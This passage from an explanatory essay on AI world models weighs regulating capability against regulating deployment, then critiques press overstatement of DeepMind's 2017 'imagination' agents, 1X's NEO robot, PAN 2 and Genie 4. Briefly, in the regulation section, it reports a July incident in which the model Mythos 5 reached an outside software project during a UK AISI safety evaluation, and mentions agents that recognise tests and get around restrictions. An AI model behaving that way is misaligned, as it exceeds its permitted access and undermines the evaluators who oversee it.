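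Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use. Even on newer benchmarks that test physics or usefulness to robots, a model can score high and still be weak at physical reasoning. They recommend public funding for better tests, and rigorous field testing until those exist. They also want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions. Otherwise, a public agency that buys a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the seller's own simulator, as might the server company if one supplier sold it both the agent and the simulator.

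### Regulating the capability or the deployment

The brief argues that safeguards should depend on how people use a system, not on its class of model. One network may now generate video, simulate physics and control a robot, so developers could easily get around or outgrow thresholds written for each category. The same world model can also be harmless in a film studio and dangerous in a chemical plant. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, which might face fewer obligations under rules based on use, so the argument should be examined closely.

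Cohen and colleagues proposed banning some long-term planning agents, which would regulate the capability itself rather than its deployment. If they are right that tests can't reveal how a sufficiently capable planner will behave, rules that apply only from deployment would come too late. Such rules would also do little about a copy that somebody stole or used in secret.

Each side can find support in the July incident. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the software project, and UK AISI has since strengthened the security of its tests. Both facts support controlling the conditions of use. But the incident happened during a safety evaluation, at an institute that specialises in them, which supports taking precautions before anyone puts a model to work.

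The case for regulating deployment is stronger for world models and for narrow agents that use them, because the harm depends so much on what the system controls. The server company could remove most of the danger by limiting what its agent can delete and where it can connect. Rules on deployment are not enough for a general-purpose agent that can recognise tests and find ways around restrictions. Regulators would at least have to treat testing and a developer's internal use as forms of deployment, with their own limits on access.

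## Where press reports overstated the step

Most people who decide how much freedom to give an agent, including regulators and hospital managers, learn about world models from the news. Reporters have often claimed more than the researchers had shown, sometimes with encouragement from the company behind the research. Coverage of robots and simulated worlds in 2026 repeated many of the mistakes in the July 2017 coverage of DeepMind's "imagination" agents.

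### What DeepMind published in 2017

On July 20, 2017, DeepMind explained two new papers in a blog post by Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, *Agents that imagine and plan*. The post opens with a person who is about to put a glass on the edge of a table, imagines it falling and moves it. Pascanu and colleagues called this kind of imagination "a distinctly human ability" and wrote that algorithms would need it too to behave in equally sophisticated ways.

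The experiments used Sokoban and a game in which the agent had to steady a spaceship among several planets by firing its thrusters a fixed number of times. Agents with imagination did "considerably" better than agents without it in both games, but the post gave no success rates.

DeepMind did mention limits. Pascanu and colleagues wrote that planning works well in Go because its clear rules make outcomes easy to predict, while the real world is full of unpredictable problems. They added that imagining in complex environments takes a lot of time and resources even for the most intelligent agents, and ended by calling for further analysis. But they never said how far their two games were from the real world, and the example of the glass encouraged readers to picture a robot in a kitchen.

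The agent practised on a huge number of levels, each of them new. Press reports also mentioned that it could try each level only once, which makes it sound as if it learned from very little.

### From two games to "fully autonomous AI"

A week later, Walker (2017), in *DeepMind creates 'imaginative' AI that can create and plan*, wrote on the news site Digital Journal that the development "brings fully autonomous AI a step closer". DeepMind's post does not mention autonomy. At most, the results concerned the first kind of autonomy, working unaided for longer, since the agents finished more puzzles by themselves. People had set the agents' goals, and DeepMind had not tested whether the agents could safely act without approval.

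Walker also presented the glass example as something the agent could do. He wrote that DeepMind's "breakthrough development" lets an agent consider that the glass may fall and place it in the centre of the table. The agents in these experiments played games, and none handled a glass. Other outlets also extended the results from games to the real world. Oman Observer's *DeepMind develops artificial intelligence that can ‘imagine’* (2017) described AI that could "handle the unpredictable scenarios in real world", though it presented this as something DeepMind was still working on.

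Digital Journal's report contains two smaller errors. Walker applied the phrase "tremendous results" to the new agents, but DeepMind had used it for earlier programs such as AlphaGo. He also wrote that DeepMind had warned that its tests took place in closed, "perfect" environments. The warning was sensible, but it came from Walker. DeepMind had used "perfect" in that sense only for games like Go.

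A third error was to treat planning toward a given goal as having goals of one's own. The Independent's headline, *Google creates AI that can make its own plans and envisage consequences*, is defensible because the agent did work out its own route through a puzzle. But the article adds that such agents can decide what is right for "what it is they want to achieve", although people had written the reward. *Google Has Started Adding Imagination to Its DeepMind AI* (2017) went further and described AI that plans "without being bound by human instructions". This may come from DeepMind's remark that the agent played Sokoban without knowing the rules, but an agent that learns the rules by itself still pursues the score that people gave it.

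The headlines generally overstated the step more than the articles did. The Independent also published its article as *Google creates AI that can do things we previously thought only humans could* (2017), a claim DeepMind had encouraged with the phrase "a distinctly human ability". But the article quoted DeepMind's call for further analysis and explained why Go was an easier setting. IFLScience's *Google Develops AI That Can Predict The Future* (2017) quickly told readers not to expect *Minority Report*, the film in which police foresee crimes. The Next Web's *Google’s DeepMind made an AI that can imagine the future* (2017) called the agents' imagination "nowhere near what humans are capable of".

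Even *Google Has Started Adding Imagination to Its DeepMind AI* included the success rates missing from the post and said that the games were far simpler than the real world. Engadget's *DeepMind researchers create AI with an ‘imagination’* was the most careful of these reports. It put "imagination" in quotation marks, explained how the agents choose what to simulate, and concluded that there was "still a lot of work to be done".

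### A robot for "any prompt"

Press reports again used the word "imagination" for robots that generate a video of a task before they attempt it. The Harvard Gazette's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* called one such system a "breakthrough", although its developers had so far described it only in a preprint and a blog post. The most ambitious claims were about NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X.

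In a January press release, 1X (2026) announced that its new world model let NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". The company called this a first major step toward robots that can teach themselves to do anything a human can. The Robot Report quoted 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, on transforming "any prompt into new actions". Bernama's *1X World Model Enables NEO Humanoid Robot to Self-Learn Tasks* (2026) repeated the claim as fact and listed chores from packing a lunchbox to brushing a person's hair, but gave no success rates.

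In a technical post published the same day, 1X (2026) makes much more modest claims. A person types an instruction, and a video model generates a short clip of NEO carrying it out, starting from the robot's camera view. A second network works out which movements would produce that clip, and the robot makes them.

| | What 1X reported |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Short household actions, such as grabbing a bag of chips or opening a sliding door |
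| Length of simulation | 5 seconds of video, which took 11 seconds to generate and another second to turn into movements |
| Success rate | 30% for pulling a tissue from a box, and zero for pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face |
| Human involvement | A person writes each instruction |

1X ran each task in its main tests 30 times. NEO sometimes succeeded at actions that were missing from its robot training data, which consisted almost entirely of picking things up and putting them down. That is an achievement, and it supports LeCun's idea that a machine can learn a lot by watching, but it falls far short of showing that NEO can carry out "any prompt".

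Bernama's report, for example, presents a demonstration as reliable use. A one-minute chore would take 12 of NEO's five-second clips. If each clip worked 90% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from a failure, it would finish the chore 28% of the time. The robot would also spend almost two and a half minutes computing for the whole chore. 1X leaves longer tasks, and the replanning they would require, for future work.

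NEO also does less planning than the coverage suggests. In most of the tests it generated one clip and followed it, without comparing possible futures. When the system generated eight clips of the tissue task and the robot used the best one, success rose from 30% to 45%, but with only a few dozen attempts, the increase could be due to chance. 1X notes that a person can choose the clip, and that another AI model could do this instead. A reader who saw only the 45% might not realise that a person may have chosen the clips.

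eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026) quotes a 1X researcher who promised that any prompt could become "a fully autonomous robot action". Here "autonomous" seems to mean that nobody steers the robot's arms during the action. A reader could easily take it to mean that nobody needs to watch the robot, which is the slip from "uses a simulator" to "needs no supervision". 1X's tests did not measure how long people could leave NEO alone, and the company still expected remote operators to control some early customers' robots at times. They also did not measure whether NEO improves through its own attempts, which 1X describes mainly as a hope for the future.

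eWeek did report that pouring and drawing remained difficult and that some of the generated clips break the laws of physics. 1X calls such clips "overly optimistic", because the robot succeeds in the video but its real hand stops short of the object or goes past it.

Szkutak (2026), in *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*, handled the story best. She called the claim that NEO can act on any prompt "not entirely accurate", since nobody can tell a NEO to drive a car and expect it to parallel park. When she asked the company, a spokesperson clarified that today's robots can't take in a video and a prompt and immediately do a new task.

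### Generated worlds and the word "understanding"

In November 2026, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, a world model that takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what might happen next. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) attributed these predictions to the model's "understanding of the laws governing physics, time and space", but predicting events doesn't establish that the model understands them. PAN 2 did well on tests of physical consistency and of whether objects persist, which is evidence that it predicts well in similar situations, but how well it predicts in new ones is a separate question. One of the institute's directors was more careful, saying it had released the model partly so that researchers could find its limitations. CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn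 to adapt* (2026) was also more careful, saying the technology "aims to give machines an understanding of their surroundings".

Google's Genie 4 attracted similar claims. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) promised "advanced physics" and natural human motion in their announcement, *Genie 4*. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reported, citing DeepMind, that the model can "accurately simulate" aerodynamics and collisions. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* said only that these effects had become "more convincing". The difference matters because a robot that trains in the simulation needs accurate collisions.

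The Free Press Journal also reported that a Genie 4 scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as a Genie 3 scene, and noted that this is short for a game or a long training run. In a robotics experiment, a Gemini model broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. The newspaper described this as a way to rehearse a task before trying it in the real world, which doesn't imply that a robot can do the task.

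Google itself made the largest claim, that exploring such worlds is "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* quoted this claim but questioned it, because objects in the generated worlds can abruptly change or vanish. It also pointed out that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without having learned any physics.

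Two other pieces show how to cover such systems without dismissing them. Inc. Russia examined a physics score of 66.1 for Odyssey-3, a world model from a Californian start-up. The company got this score in a single run by selecting one of eight videos for each task, but the benchmark's rules require four runs. Without selection, the average over four runs was 63.4. *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* (Bariach, 2026) opens with a robot that learns to make sushi in a dream, then explains that this is a promise. It also distinguishes the models an agent uses internally to plan from the generated worlds in which it can train.

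### A vision without a product

In March 2026, after LeCun's company AMI Labs announced its funding, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* described world models as "a new breed that can understand the real physical world with real intelligence". But the article also quoted AMI's own statement that it "aims to build" such systems, and reported that LeCun had given no definite date for a first model.

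Six months later, AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI had not announced a product with tasks, a simulation length or a success rate that reporters could check. Research such as V-JEPA 2 shows that the idea has promise, but not that AMI has a working system.

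Journalists who let LeCun explain the aim avoided the mistake about who chooses the goals. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, for example, repeats his remark that people can give such systems goals and that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". The remark makes clear that people choose the goals, but it overstates how safe the systems are, because a planner can still have a badly written objective or a world model that makes wrong predictions.

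### Reports that agents cannot plan

Some coverage instead understated what language models could do. In March 2026, *World Models*, an article in The Sociable, said that language models had a "fundamental inability to plan actions in dynamic environments" and argued that adding parameters or data would not fix it. That was already out of date as a general claim. OpenAI's o1 had solved nearly all of the small Blocksworld problems in 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later did better than the best conventional planner on harder tasks.

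Results on those puzzles may not carry over to real environments, because the puzzles have fixed rules and real environments change. But coding agents work in an environment that changes with each action, and they were already completing software tasks that take a person several hours. Their success is hard to reconcile with a fundamental inability, though it doesn't show how much planning contributed.

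The argument that the problem lies in the architecture is also weak. The Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody had built a planner into it. Mint describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the board internally. When researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed to match. So a model trained on sequences of symbols can learn to represent the situation behind them and use that representation.

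The Sociable's article is more persuasive about physical skill. It gives the example of a robot stacking boxes. A language model that can work out which box to move first may still be unable to determine how hard to grip it.

Mistakes like this often start with a result that was correct when it was published. The language models that Kambhampati's group tested in 2022 and 2023 did plan badly. The mistake was to treat that finding as a permanent limit on all language models.

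Headlines can also make a narrow claim sound broader. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end. But The News International quotes him as saying that they are "becoming really good at generating code", and that this won't lead to human-level intelligence. That is a forecast about how far one approach can go, and it could be right even though current language models can plan.

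### What to check in a new announcement

Suppose a company announces that its delivery robot "imagines" each route and works autonomously in hospitals. A reader can check most of the claim by finding the company's technical report and looking for the following:

- **What the robot did.** Descriptions of human thinking, and sentences with "aims to" or "could", are not results.
- **How many attempts it made and how many failed.** Even 30 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. At 50 deliveries a day, that could mean about five failures a day.
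- **Whether anyone selected the best result.** A score for the best of eight attempts says little about a robot that gets one.
- **How long the predictions stay accurate.** A five-second prediction can help a robot open a door, but not plan a ten-minute trip through a hospital.
- **When the robot uses the world model.** It may compare several routes before it moves, follow a single prediction, or use the model only in training.
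- **How the same robot does without the world model.** Otherwise better motors or more training data might explain the improvement.
- **What people still do.** The company should report how often staff rescued the robot, who approved its actions and who chose its destinations. These are three separate questions, and the word "autonomous" answers none of them.
- **Which version the company tested, and when.** This matters just as much for a report that a system can't do something, because a newer model may already be able to do it.
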